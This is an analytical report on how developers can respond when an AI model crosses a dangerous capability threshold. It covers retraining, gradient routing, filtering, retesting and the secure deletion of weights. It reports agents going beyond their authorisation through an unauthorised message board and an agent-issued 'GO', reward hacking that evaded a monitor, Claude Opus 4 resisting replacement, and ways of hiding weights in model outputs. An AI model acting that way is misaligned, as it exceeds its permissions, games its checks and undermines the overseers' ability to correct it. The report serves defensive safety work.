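To change reinforcement learning (RL), a developer usually needs to go back only as far as a checkpoint from before the flawed training, or can continue from the current checkpoint with better tasks. Changing RL mainly affects what the model tends to do, so it can greatly reduce dangerous behaviour while leaving the model able to cause harm.

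After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board during the incident. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward the model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

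A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for success and 0 for anything else. On an impossible task, a model that stops gets 0 points, while a model that cheats and goes undetected once in 20 attempts averages 0.05, so training favours cheating. If the grader also gives 0.2 points for correctly reporting that the task is broken, stopping to report it scores higher than cheating.

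But the grader has to distinguish broken tasks from solvable ones. If it gave 0.2 points for every such report, the model would score better by giving up on any task it could solve less than one time in five, and would learn to abandon hard but useful work. Some tasks in a test like this one may have no known solution, so the developer first has to find out which ones can be solved.

OpenAI is also building tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. In July, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised this was outside its task. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other new tasks teach models to stay within their original permissions when they come across passwords, new tools or persuasive messages during long assignments.

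An alternative is to use a monitor to detect cheating and penalise the model for it. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed how this can backfire in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic puzzles for which it also had to supply the program that checked its answer. The monitor could recognise one kind of cheating, in which the model replaced the checking program with one that accepts any answer. When penalised for this, the model stopped doing it but learned to remove one of the puzzle's rules from the checking program instead, which it did in about 26% of attempts. The monitor could not recognise this second kind of cheating, so a developer relying on it would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating.

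Ward and colleagues avoided this by applying gradient routing to behaviour. Before RL, they added two sets of new neurons to the model. Normally both sets learned, but only one learned from attempts that the monitor flagged, and they removed that set after training. The monitor never affected the reward, so the model gained nothing by evading it. Cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before RL. However, the researchers had chosen the monitor's blind spot, and a real monitor will have many that nobody knows about. Still, a developer could use the method after a problem has appeared, as long as it has a checkpoint from before RL.

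A model can become both more dangerous in ability and better behaved, and Astra is an especially clear example. It is a much better hacker than the older GPT-5.6 Sol but, unlike Sol, never attacked the surrounding systems in OpenAI's honeypot tests. OpenAI credits several changes, from interventions in pretraining to more careful and consistent grading in RL. Comparing two different models can't show how much each change contributed.

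Better behaviour gives limited protection against people who try to misuse the model. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests where users tried to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got through, so OpenAI adds other safeguards, but neither these nor the refusals stop someone who has stolen the weights.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 29 September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal alignment tests.

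This was not a capability crossing. OpenAI had found the original Astra to be Critical four weeks earlier and released it with extra safeguards. The known complaints about GPT-6.1 Astra all concern its behaviour, and nothing published suggests it had reached a new threshold.

OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for research and further training. If so, the company probably judged that the later stages of training were at fault and that it could repeat or extend them with different tasks and rewards. Redoing those stages is a reasonable response to bad behaviour and much cheaper than a new pretraining run, but it would be a poor response to a dangerous ability, because the base model would already contain most of the knowledge behind it.

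### Whether a dangerous ability can be separated from a useful one

The main objection to any attempt to remove an ability is that the dangerous part may be inseparable from something people need. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when the two overlap substantially, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. How serious the problem is depends on the subject.

Some evidence suggests that filtering can separate dangerous biology knowledge from ordinary biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost most of their weapons-related knowledge, with little effect on school and college biology. Chen and colleagues also found no significant drop in chemistry or biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise scientific facts because a model can learn them only from a small set of documents. Filtering has been less successful with general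 tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on particular facts.

Anthropic's experience has been less encouraging. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, has written that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on its models' abilities in those fields. A larger effect would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expects filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly the company tried.

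The two findings are compatible. The published experiments used fairly small models and tested facts with multiple-choice questions. A company has to judge whether an advanced model can help someone through a long practical project, and general laboratory knowledge, good reasoning and access to scientific papers may be enough for that. Removing specific facts therefore makes a model less dangerous but may not bring it below a threshold. It would hinder research less if the company kept a second version with those facts for vetted biologists, since most users never need advanced virology.

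The objection is much stronger for cybersecurity. To repair a flaw in a program, a model has to find it and work out what an attacker could do with it, and both abilities also help an attacker. Writing a working attack is a further step, but it relies on the same detailed knowledge of how software uses memory and handles input. Removing all of this would probably leave the model poor at programming, which is among the most valuable things these models do.

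GRAM's cybersecurity module does not resolve this objection. Roland and colleagues trained it on scientific papers about security and left ordinary computer code in the main part of the network. Their results show that removing the module makes the model worse at predicting such papers, but not that it makes the model worse at breaking into a browser. No experiment discussed here removed advanced hacking ability from a model while leaving its programming skill intact.

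A developer could leave hacking exercises out of RL, which might keep the model from becoming a practised attacker. But ordinary programming tasks also teach patience, debugging and tool use, so much of the ability might come back anyway. When OpenAI found that Astra was Critical, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use, and gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. It did not try to remove the ability. When a model crosses a cybersecurity threshold, safeguards like these are currently more realistic than removal.

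### Retesting a changed model

A low score on the test that first revealed the crossing is not enough to say that the ability is gone. It could mean that the model has lost the ability, that it has learned to refuse, or that a little retraining would bring the ability back. Before making such a claim, a developer should run these tests on the final version of the model, after RL and all other training:

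1. Repeat the original test with strong elicitation and without refusals, and include practical tasks. Multiple-choice questions alone can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gives a score of 46%, when random guessing would give 25%.
2. Give the model search tools and relevant documents, because it may be able to use knowledge it no longer holds.
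3. Retrain copies on dangerous text, in increasing amounts, and record the score at each stage.
4. Retrain other copies on harmless text, to see whether an ordinary customer could restore the ability by accident.
5. Hold back some facts from the retraining text and ask about them afterwards, as Deeb and Roger did. If the model knows them, it never lost them.
6. Combine retraining with relevant documents. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood this attack.

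The developer should judge the model by its highest score on any of these tests, and the whole confidence interval around that score should lie below the threshold.

The amount of retraining matters as well. Any model can learn a subject from enough text, so a developer should compare the changed model with one that never learned it:

relearning ratio = text needed to restore the ability / text needed by a model that never had it

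In the Wikipedia experiment, the strictly filtered model can serve as the comparison. The ratio for gradient routing is then 92 / 92, or 1, which means the changed model had no head start. The ratio for unlearning with RMU is 13 / 92, or about 0.14, so most of the knowledge was probably still there.

A developer of a very large model will rarely have a version that never learned the subject, because training one would cost as much as starting again. The developer can estimate the ratio with smaller models, but the result may not hold for the large one. Roland and colleagues found that a model's resistance to a fixed amount of retraining changed with its size.

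Attacks can show that a model still has an ability, but they can't show that the ability is gone, because a better attack might succeed where the others failed. A developer should therefore report what it tried, for example that retraining the model on 300 million tokens and giving it search tools did not bring it back to the threshold. Until the developer can report a result at least that strong, it should protect the changed model as though the ability were still there.

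## Deleting the weights

A developer that rolls back or changes its training method still has the checkpoints that crossed the threshold, and must guard them as long as they exist. Deleting them ends the risk of theft if the developer finds every copy. No developer is known to have deleted an advanced model because of its abilities. The best guides are therefore the standard rules for erasing secret data and the cases in which US regulators have made companies destroy much smaller models.

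### What counts as the model

A freeze should come first, because it stops the copies from multiplying while the developer decides what to erase. The rest of the procedure is:

1. Decide in writing which files count as the model and which records to keep.
2. Have lawyers check whether a court or an investigator needs any of the files.
3. Erase the files and their encryption keys, with two people present.
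4. Have someone who took no part in the erasing check the result.
5. Record each erasure, with its date, its method and the people who carried it out.
6. Keep looking for copies, and repeat the process for any that turn up.

The first step is easy to get wrong because the weights are also stored in files that don't look like weights. In the imaginary trillion-parameter model, each checkpoint includes a 2 TB file of working weights, and the optimiser's files contain a 4 TB master copy of the same numbers. A developer that erases the weights file but keeps the rest of the training state still has the whole model.

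Some systems also save only the changes since an earlier checkpoint, and some derivative models are stored only as a small file of adjustments to a base model. Anyone who has both the changes and the starting weights can rebuild the model.

| Material | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of every checkpoint that is or may be over the threshold | Anyone who has them can run the model | Erase |
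| Optimiser's files | They contain a master copy of the weights | Erase |
| Files of changes or adjustments | They restore the model if the starting point survives | Erase |
| Backups and partners' copies | They are as dangerous as the originals | Erase, with written confirmation from each partner |
| Models trained further from the weights | They probably keep much of the ability | Erase |
| Models trained on the outputs | They may have learned the ability | Test, then erase or freeze |
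| Text and code the model wrote | Another model could learn from it | Remove from training data |
| Logs and test results | They help explain what happened, but may contain working attacks | Keep under restricted access |

Partners include outside testers and cloud companies that hold the weights. A tester who used the model only over a network connection has no copy to delete but may have kept its outputs.

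### Three ways to erase a file

Many American organisations follow guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) when they dispose of sensitive data. The July 2025 public draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". How thoroughly a developer has to erase a model's weights therefore depends on who might try to recover them. For a dangerous model, that includes states with advanced laboratories.

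Overwriting uses the drive's normal commands to replace the old data with new. On an ordinary magnetic disk, this typically hinders recovery even in a laboratory. Some organisations used to overwrite a disk up to 39 times, but NIST advises against repeated passes because they add very little protection.

Overwriting is less reliable on flash drives, which are common in fast storage. A flash drive spreads writes across many cells to even out the wear, so new data may land in different cells from the data it is meant to replace. The drive also has spare capacity that normal commands can't reach. In NIST's example, the user can reach only 900 GB of a drive's 1,024 GB of physical storage. A thousand such drives could hold 124 TB of leftover data, though most of it would be fragments. Many drives have a built-in command that also erases the hidden areas, but the user has to trust that the manufacturer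 implemented it correctly.

Physical destruction avoids that problem. NIST lists incinerating, melting and disintegrating among the methods. It recommends shredding or pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that a small piece can still be readable. Shooting a hole through a drive leaves parts of it intact. Strong magnets do not erase flash, and may break a drive without removing its data.

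The forty full checkpoints of the imaginary model would fit on 70 drives of 8 TB each, so destroying the drives would cost almost nothing compared with the training. But this works only if the drives hold nothing else. Cloud storage spreads a file over many machines that also hold other people's data, and the developer usually has no access to those machines. NIST notes that cryptographic erasure may then be the only workable method.

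Cryptographic erasure destroys the key instead of the data. If the developer encrypted the weights before storing them, anyone who finds the files after the key is destroyed can't read them. Destroying a typical 256-bit (32-byte) key can make 560 TB unreadable, and NIST estimates that this usually takes a fraction of a second. The method also works on encrypted copies that the developer has lost track of, or that a thief took without the key.

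Cryptographic erasure fails if any copy of the key survives, and a key short enough to write on a slip of paper is much easier to hide or overlook than a 2 TB file. A developer that followed good practice during a freeze will have made a well-protected backup of its keys, and now has to destroy that backup too. NIST's draft also rules out the method if someone stored the data unencrypted before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether this happened. The final guidelines, which NIST (2025) released in September, also clarify when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the storage device.

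A developer should therefore encrypt every checkpoint when first saving it. To delete a checkpoint, the developer can destroy the keys first, which gives immediate protection, and then erase or destroy the drives in case a key has survived.

NIST recommends two checks after the erasure. Verification confirms that the chosen technique ran to completion, for example by reading the tool's error report. Validation determines whether the technique was suitable and covered the right data. An erasure can pass verification but fail validation, as when a magnet works as intended on a flash drive but leaves all the data in place. NIST then recommends a certificate for each device, listing the device's serial number, the method and tool used, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result.

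### Why nobody can show that no copy is left

A sanitisation certificate covers one device. NIST warns that if an organisation has lost track of its devices, its records will show that it sanitised particular ones but not whether it sanitised them all. The guidelines also assume that the organisation knows where its sensitive data is.

An inspector can watch an engineer melt a drive that holds the weights, but to confirm that no other copy exists, the inspector would have to search every drive in the world, including any held by thieves. Better erasure tools don't help confirm this. The developer can only collect evidence that other copies are unlikely.

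Small gaps in that evidence add up. In the earlier example of a freeze, the developer had 23 sets of dangerous weights. If it has a 98% chance of finding and erasing each one, and the chances are independent, the probability that it erases all 23 is:

0.98²³ ≈ 63%

Being 95% sure of deleting every copy would require a success rate of nearly 99.8% for each one. The most effective preparation is to make fewer copies.

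Records of network traffic could help show that no copy of the weights left the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that removes places where data could be hidden in network messages, evens out their timing, and stores a hash of everything that passes through. An inspector can later ask the operator to account for any part of the traffic. The design should work for clusters of more than 100,000 chips with hardware already on sale.

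But a model's ordinary outputs can carry hidden data, at a rate the paper puts at tens of megabits per second for a fully used cluster. At 20 megabits per second, an operator could smuggle out the imaginary model's weights, compressed to 0.5 TB, in a little over two days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise notes that declared outputs may look harmless while containing an encoded model. The traffic record also can't cover anything that left before the device was installed.

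Other evidence could come from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a proposal, based on Shavit's, for each chip to keep hashes of the weights in its memory. The hashes might expose a supposedly deleted model if someone ran it on a monitored chip, but they would not reveal a copy stored offline.

### Proofs of secure erasure

In one narrow case, a device can prove that it has erased everything it held. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, introduced the method for cheap devices such as sensors, whose owners want to clear out malicious software from a distance. It works like this:

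1. A verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold.
2. The device writes them to memory, which overwrites everything else.
3. The device sends the same bits back, and the verifier compares them with the originals.

The proof depends on the bits being random, because nobody can compress random data. Suppose that the device secretly keeps m bits of its old contents. It then has no room for m bits of the verifier's data and has to guess them, so its chance of passing is at most:

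1 / 2ᵐ

If it tries to keep even 100 bits, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰.

Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version with a short reply. The device calculates a keyed hash of all the data, using the last bits to arrive as the key, so it can't start until it has received everything. The verifier can't safely shorten its own message by sending a "seed" from which the device generates the rest, because a dishonest device could store the seed, keep its old data and regenerate the numbers whenever it needed them.

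Perito and Tsudik had to assume that the verifier knows the size of the memory, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no help. The last assumption is the weakest. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, point out that a device can easily defeat such a protocol if another machine can calculate the answer for it. They designed protocols that are secure even when the device has outside help. The verifier sends a series of quick questions and times the replies, so the device has no time to consult a distant machine. A signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a helper would have to be within 1.5 km to contribute to a reply that arrives within 10 microseconds.

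These protocols guarantee a little less. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, give an example with 8 KB of memory and 71 timed questions. If the device is allowed at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of cheating successfully, the protocol proves that 90% of its memory was erased. They tested seven protocols on three small devices and found them practical, though slow devices needed several seconds. They also note that this kind of erasure is not meant to prevent data recovery in a laboratory. The largest device they tested had 440 KB of memory, and the imaginary model's weights are about 4.5 million times as large.

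samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, has proposed using the same idea on AI clusters. The verifier would fill the whole cluster's memory with random numbers and read them back, without having to trust the operator's hardware, and the aim is to finish in minutes. This seems feasible for a small cluster. A thousand chips with 80 GB of memory each hold 80 TB, which a connection of one terabit (trillion bits) per second could fill in about 11 minutes.

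samdorey acknowledges that a small part of the memory may be impossible to wipe. If that part is 1% of the 80 TB, or 0.8 TB, it is enough to hide the compressed weights. The verifier would have to reduce the unwipeable part to below about 0.6% of the memory to rule out a complete copy.

Even a perfect wipe of a cluster can't confirm that a model is gone, because the operator could have copied the weights to a disk elsewhere beforehand. Verification designers seem to recognise this limit. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on network taps by default and treats memory checks as an optional addition. Proofs of erasure could still be useful for confirming that a borrowed or inspected cluster is empty.

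### Rebuilding a deleted model

After deleting the weights, the developer still has the training data, the code, the records of the run and the staff who know how they trained the model. If it also has enough chips, it can train a similar model again. It could delete the data, code and records too, but it probably needs most of them for its other models, and its engineers would remember the rest.

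Rebuilding also gets cheaper every year as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

original computing / rᵗ

If the computing needed falls threefold each year, rebuilding after two years takes one ninth of the original computing. The best-known estimate is close to that rate. In 2024, Ho and colleagues, working with the research organisation Epoch AI, calculated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the likely range was wide, from five to 14 months. The table applies this estimate to the 80 days of training behind checkpoint 40, assuming the same number of chips.

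| Time for the computing needed to halve | Share needed after one year | Share needed after two years | Training time after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 55% | 30% | 24 days |
| 8 months | 35% | 13% | 10 days |
| 5 months | 19% | 4% | 3 days |

These figures are only a rough guide. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they break into computers, and their data ended before reinforcement learning became so important. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the gain in that period came from one change in network design, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Progress of that kind may not continue steadily.

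The developer can rebuild even faster if it kept an earlier checkpoint. If it deletes checkpoints 31 to 40 but keeps checkpoint 30, then even without better methods it has only 20 days of training to repeat. The deletion then makes little difference to what the developer can do.

A criminal group could run stolen weights on a few powerful servers, but could not afford the chips, data and specialists needed to train the model. Deleting the weights keeps the capability from such groups until somebody releases a comparable model or training becomes cheap enough for them. A large state could probably train its own model, so deletion would only delay it.

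### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered several companies to destroy models along with the data they came from. It had already applied the idea in 2019 to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The main cases since then are:

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What had to be deleted or destroyed |
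|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, photo storage (2021) | It misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, face data used without consent, and models built with users' photos |
| WW and Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children (2022) | They collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission | The data, and models or algorithms built with it |
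| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | It used face recognition without reasonable safeguards and wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | The images, and algorithms or other products built with them |
| Avast, security software (2024) | It sold records of its users' web browsing | The records passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and products or algorithms built with them |

Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and then had to confirm this in a written statement under penalty of perjury. WW had to give a sworn statement too. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies that had received its images to delete them. The FTC can demand further records and seek penalties if a company breaks an order, but the main evidence of deletion in these cases was the company's own statement.

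A sworn statement that the weights were deleted gives some protection against lying, because it makes a named person liable. It gives much less protection against honest mistakes, such as overlooking a checkpoint, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

The FTC could tolerate a missed copy because its main purpose was to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, and one forgotten file would hardly have undermined that. If a model can attack well-defended systems, a single missed copy could defeat the purpose of deleting it. Rite Aid is the closest precedent, since the FTC objected to the harm the system did as well as to how the company handled the images. Even then, the FTC was acting against a system that worked badly rather than one that was too capable, which is the concern when a model crosses a capability threshold.

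The Everalbum case also shows that deleting a model may change little if the developer can still make another. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer face recognition model that used none of the photos in question.

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a regulator could order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 required the company to destroy its pirated copies of books, but not its models.

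### The case for keeping the weights

Deleting the weights after an incident destroys evidence. Logs record what a model did, but investigators may need to run the model again, or examine its internal activity, to find out why. Anthropic could not find a definitive cause for the severe biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5 even with the model available, and it could hardly have kept looking without the weights. Deletion also makes it impossible to discover later that the crossing was a false alarm.

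The need to investigate is a good reason to delay deletion but a weaker reason to cancel it, because investigators rarely need all forty checkpoints, and only for a limited time. The developer could keep one copy of each checkpoint that matters, write down the questions it wants to answer, and set a deletion date that only someone outside the project can postpone. Otherwise the developer could keep a dangerous model indefinitely on the grounds that it is still investigating.

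Safety researchers would also lose material to study. They can replace some of it by creating a fault on purpose, as Qi and colleagues did when they trained a Claude model to cheat. But a fault that develops by itself may differ from one created on purpose, as Taylor and colleagues suspect is the case with sandbagging. Keeping the weights therefore seems most valuable when a model has behaved in a way nobody can explain. If the model is dangerous only because it is capable, researchers will soon have others like it to study.

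The law may forbid deletion. Under the rules of US federal courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic data. If it destroys the data to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the contents were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. These rules can override a company's deletion policy. In May 2025, a court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, and the duty lasted until September.

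A developer whose model has just broken into another company's systems should expect lawsuits, so it can't erase the weights right away. It can ask the court for permission to delete them and offer to leave one encrypted copy with a neutral custodian. The court may accept this, since it needs the evidence but not every copy. NIST also advises organisations to consult the people responsible for keeping records before erasing anything.

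### Anthropic's promise and the interests of models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of any model put to "significant internal use" from then on. It promised to keep them for at least the lifetime of the company. Anthropic also interviews each model before retiring it and records its preferences, but does not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

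Anthropic's promise covers an unreleased model if staff have made "significant" use of it, a term the company does not define. A model that staff used widely for weeks before its launch would presumably qualify. A checkpoint that crossed a threshold in the middle of training, and that only testers had run, probably would not. The promise mentions only weights, so Anthropic could keep the promise and still delete the rest of the training state, earlier checkpoints, and versions trained without refusals.

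For a few months, this promise could have conflicted with Anthropic's safety policy. Until February 2026, the policy allowed Anthropic to store a model only if it was well below the thresholds or had the required safeguards, and included the promise to delete weights the company could not secure. The preservation promise has no exception for that case, so if Anthropic had been unable to secure a released model, it would have had to break one of the two promises. The conflict ended when Anthropic removed the deletion clause and left the preservation promise in place.

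Anthropic's reasons for keeping old models include their value to researchers and to users who are attached to them. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved to avoid being replaced when it had no acceptable alternative. A model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to resist, but a developer can more directly remove the opportunity to resist by stopping the model before beginning the deletion.

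The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic remains uncertain about Claude's moral status. In a discussion on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, a sceptic dismisses today's models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers", and a reader replies that people with permanent amnesia are in a fairly similar predicament.

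Nobody can currently tell whether the model has interests, but the developer may not need to know. A stored model that isn't running has no more experiences than a deleted one, so all it could lose through deletion is the chance of being run again. That chance deserves some consideration if keeping the weights involves little expense or risk. It deserves much less if a thief could use the weights to help kill thousands of people, because those people certainly have interests and the model only might.

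Keeping weights for decades also creates a considerable risk of theft. If the chance is 1% a year, it is about 18% over 20 years. The consequences of theft will usually shrink as other models catch up and defences improve, so the early years matter most. If a company promises to keep weights for its lifetime and then fails, the weights could end up among its assets in bankruptcy, in the hands of people whose job is to sell them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for others to take over weights that nobody can yet release safely. For a dangerous model, the developer would have to choose that successor in advance and check its security.

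## Choosing between the options

A developer can lift a freeze within hours, but it can't bring back deleted weights except by training them again. It should therefore take reversible steps first, and use the time to answer four questions:

1. Which routes to harm are open: theft, misuse by insiders, or unauthorised actions by the model?
2. For each open route, does a working safeguard exist, or could the developer build one soon?
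3. Does the problem lie in what the model can do or in how it tends to behave?
4. Which of the remaining choices could the developer still reverse if it proved wrong?

The ways a model could lead to harm depend mostly on the stage of training. During pretraining, a model only predicts text and has no tools to attack anything with, so the danger comes from thieves and insiders. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use software, so it could also take unauthorised actions itself.

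Safeguards can take anywhere from weeks to years to build. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) considered how Anthropic could protect its weights from state-backed attackers. He led the work on the company's new policy but was giving his own views. He saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security within about two years unless Anthropic paused development, "potentially for years", or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. A developer facing such a delay can keep the weights offline, delete them or accept the risk of theft.

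Rolling back the model and retraining it on better tasks can often correct bad behaviour, but a dangerous ability tends to return under any training recipe that produces a useful model, unless the ability depends on a narrow body of facts.

Resuming is only partly reversible. The developer can stop the run again, but it can't undo any attack the model carried out in the meantime, and each new checkpoint is another dangerous file to protect.

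| Option | Theft of the weights | Misuse by insiders | Unauthorised actions | Can the developer reverse it? | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Still possible, but harder | Only by the few with access | Stop | Yes | The list of copies is complete, and nobody has run them |
| Resume | Easier, because more people and machines handle the weights | Possible again | Possible again | Partly | The safeguards work against the model now in training |
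| Roll back | No change until the later checkpoints are under lock or gone | No change until then | Rarer, if the fault began after the chosen checkpoint | Yes, while the later checkpoints exist | The run continued from the right checkpoint, without material from later ones |
| Change the recipe | Less harmful, if retraining can't easily restore the ability | Less harmful, on the same condition | Rarer, if the old tasks or rewards caused them | Yes, at the cost of more training | The ability or fault does not return under strong tests |
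| Delete | Ends, if no copy survives | Ends, if no copy survives | End, if no copy survives | No | No copy or key survives, which nobody can fully prove |

The answers to the four questions lead to these rules, and more than one may apply:

- If an open route has no working safeguard, keep the model frozen.
- If every open route has a safeguard that has withstood serious attacks, resume in short stages.
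- If bad behaviour began at a known point, roll back to before it and change the tasks that caused it.
- If the ability depends on a narrow body of facts, start a new run on filtered data.
- If the developer can't protect the weights for as long as it wants to keep them, delete them.

### When deletion is worth the loss

The last rule requires a comparison between two losses. Deletion certainly costs the developer its model, while storage might lead to a theft. If p is the chance that somebody steals the weights during storage, deletion is the better choice when:

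p × harm from a theft > harm from losing the model

Suppose, for illustration, that the model is worth $1 billion and that its theft would cause $200 billion in damage on average. Theft would then do 200 times as much harm as losing the model, so deleting it is better than storing it only if the chance of theft during storage exceeds 1/200, or 0.5%.

Three complications shift this break-even figure. The developer may be able to rebuild the model, so that it recovers a share r of the loss. Deletion may destroy evidence, whose value is e times that of the model. And some copies may escape deletion, which then removes only a share d of the risk of theft. With these included, deletion wins if:

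p > (1 − r + e) / (200 × d)

| Assumption | Chance of theft above which deletion wins |
|---|---|
| No complications | 0.5% |
| Rebuilding recovers 80% of the loss | 0.1% |
| The lost evidence is worth half as much as the model | 0.75% |
| Deletion removes only 63% of the risk, because copies may survive | 0.8% |
| All three | 0.6% |

The 63% is the developer's chance of erasing all 23 sets of weights in the earlier example. Using it here assumes that one surviving copy is as easy to steal as the whole collection. In practice, the copies a developer overlooks are likely to be the worst protected, so they may account for most of the risk of theft. If deletion removed only a quarter of that risk, the break-even chance would rise to 2%. The developer would do better to search for overlooked copies before it destroys the well-guarded ones.

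Rebuilding also makes less difference than the table suggests, because a thief could steal the new model too. If the developer rebuilds halfway through the time it would have stored the original, deletion avoids only about half of the risk, and the break-even figure rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

How long a model is stored matters as much as how securely it is stored. At a 1% chance of theft per year, the cumulative risk passes 0.5% after six months. At 0.1% per year, that takes five years. A developer that can't yet decide can therefore give itself more time by improving security.

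The developer loses the model if it is deleted, but a theft would mostly harm other people. A developer that counted only a tenth of that harm would use a ratio of 20 and would not delete the model until the chance of theft passed 5%. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set, or at least review, the ratio.

### A cyber threshold crossed during RL

Suppose the hypothetical trillion-parameter model crosses a cybersecurity threshold at checkpoint 40, during RL, and so far has not attacked anything outside its tasks. All three routes to harm are open, but the developer can build safeguards against each in weeks or months. Removing the model's cybersecurity ability would probably ruin its programming ability too.

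The developer should freeze the model while it repairs the training environment, then resume in short stages with the model isolated and monitored. Before release, the developer should add refusals and restrict access to the most dangerous functions. Rolling back would only postpone crossing the threshold, and deletion would destroy a useful model even though workable safeguards are available.

OpenAI took a similar course with Astra, but let work continue if it already met the new security requirements. That was riskier than a full freeze because it relied on OpenAI correctly judging which jobs were secure.

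Restricting access also hinders some defensive work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would keep agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own weaknesses. The developer should therefore plan early access for vetted defenders while the model is still in training.

The recommendation would change in several cases. If the model attacked surrounding systems in honeypot tests, the developer should roll back to a checkpoint from before the tasks that taught it to do so, and change those tasks. If an attack exercise revealed a way out that the monitors missed, the freeze should last until engineers had closed it. If someone released a comparable model that anybody could download, theft would matter much less and the developer could relax its storage rules. The developer would still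 need to isolate the run, because its own model could do as much damage as before.

### A biological weapons threshold crossed in pretraining

Suppose instead that the model crosses a biological weapons threshold before RL has begun. It doesn't act on its own, but it hasn't learned to refuse requests, so any thief or insider who can run it can use its full ability.

How strongly the developer must protect the model depends on which threshold it has crossed. Anthropic distinguishes two in version 3.4 of its policy. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known types of weapon. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

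For the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that all companies guard against opportunistic theft. For the higher one, it thinks they would probably need security close to RAND's SL4, which should withstand most operations by leading state-sponsored groups. Anthropic promises less for its own models, committing only to protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, applied to more uses.

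If the model has crossed only the lower threshold, the developer can pause the run, confirm the result, and resume training on a restricted cluster. It should add refusals and other protections against misuse in post-training, and keep the model away from most staff until then.

If the model has crossed the higher threshold, the developer would do better to freeze it, start again with filtered data, and delete the old checkpoints. Because starting again would discard 80 days of training, the developer should first train small models with and without the filter to see how much of the ability the filter removes. The case for deletion is also stronger at this threshold, because a theft could do far more than 200 times the harm of losing the model. If it would do 10,000 times the harm, deletion is the better choice once the chance of theft exceeds 0.01%.

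The small models may recover most of the ability as soon as testers give them relevant scientific papers. A filtered run would then take 80 days and achieve little. The developer could continue with the old weights if it had security close to SL4. Otherwise, it should delete them. If the retest showed that the original score came from leaked answers, the developer could resume the run.

### An AI research threshold crossed by a model that deceives

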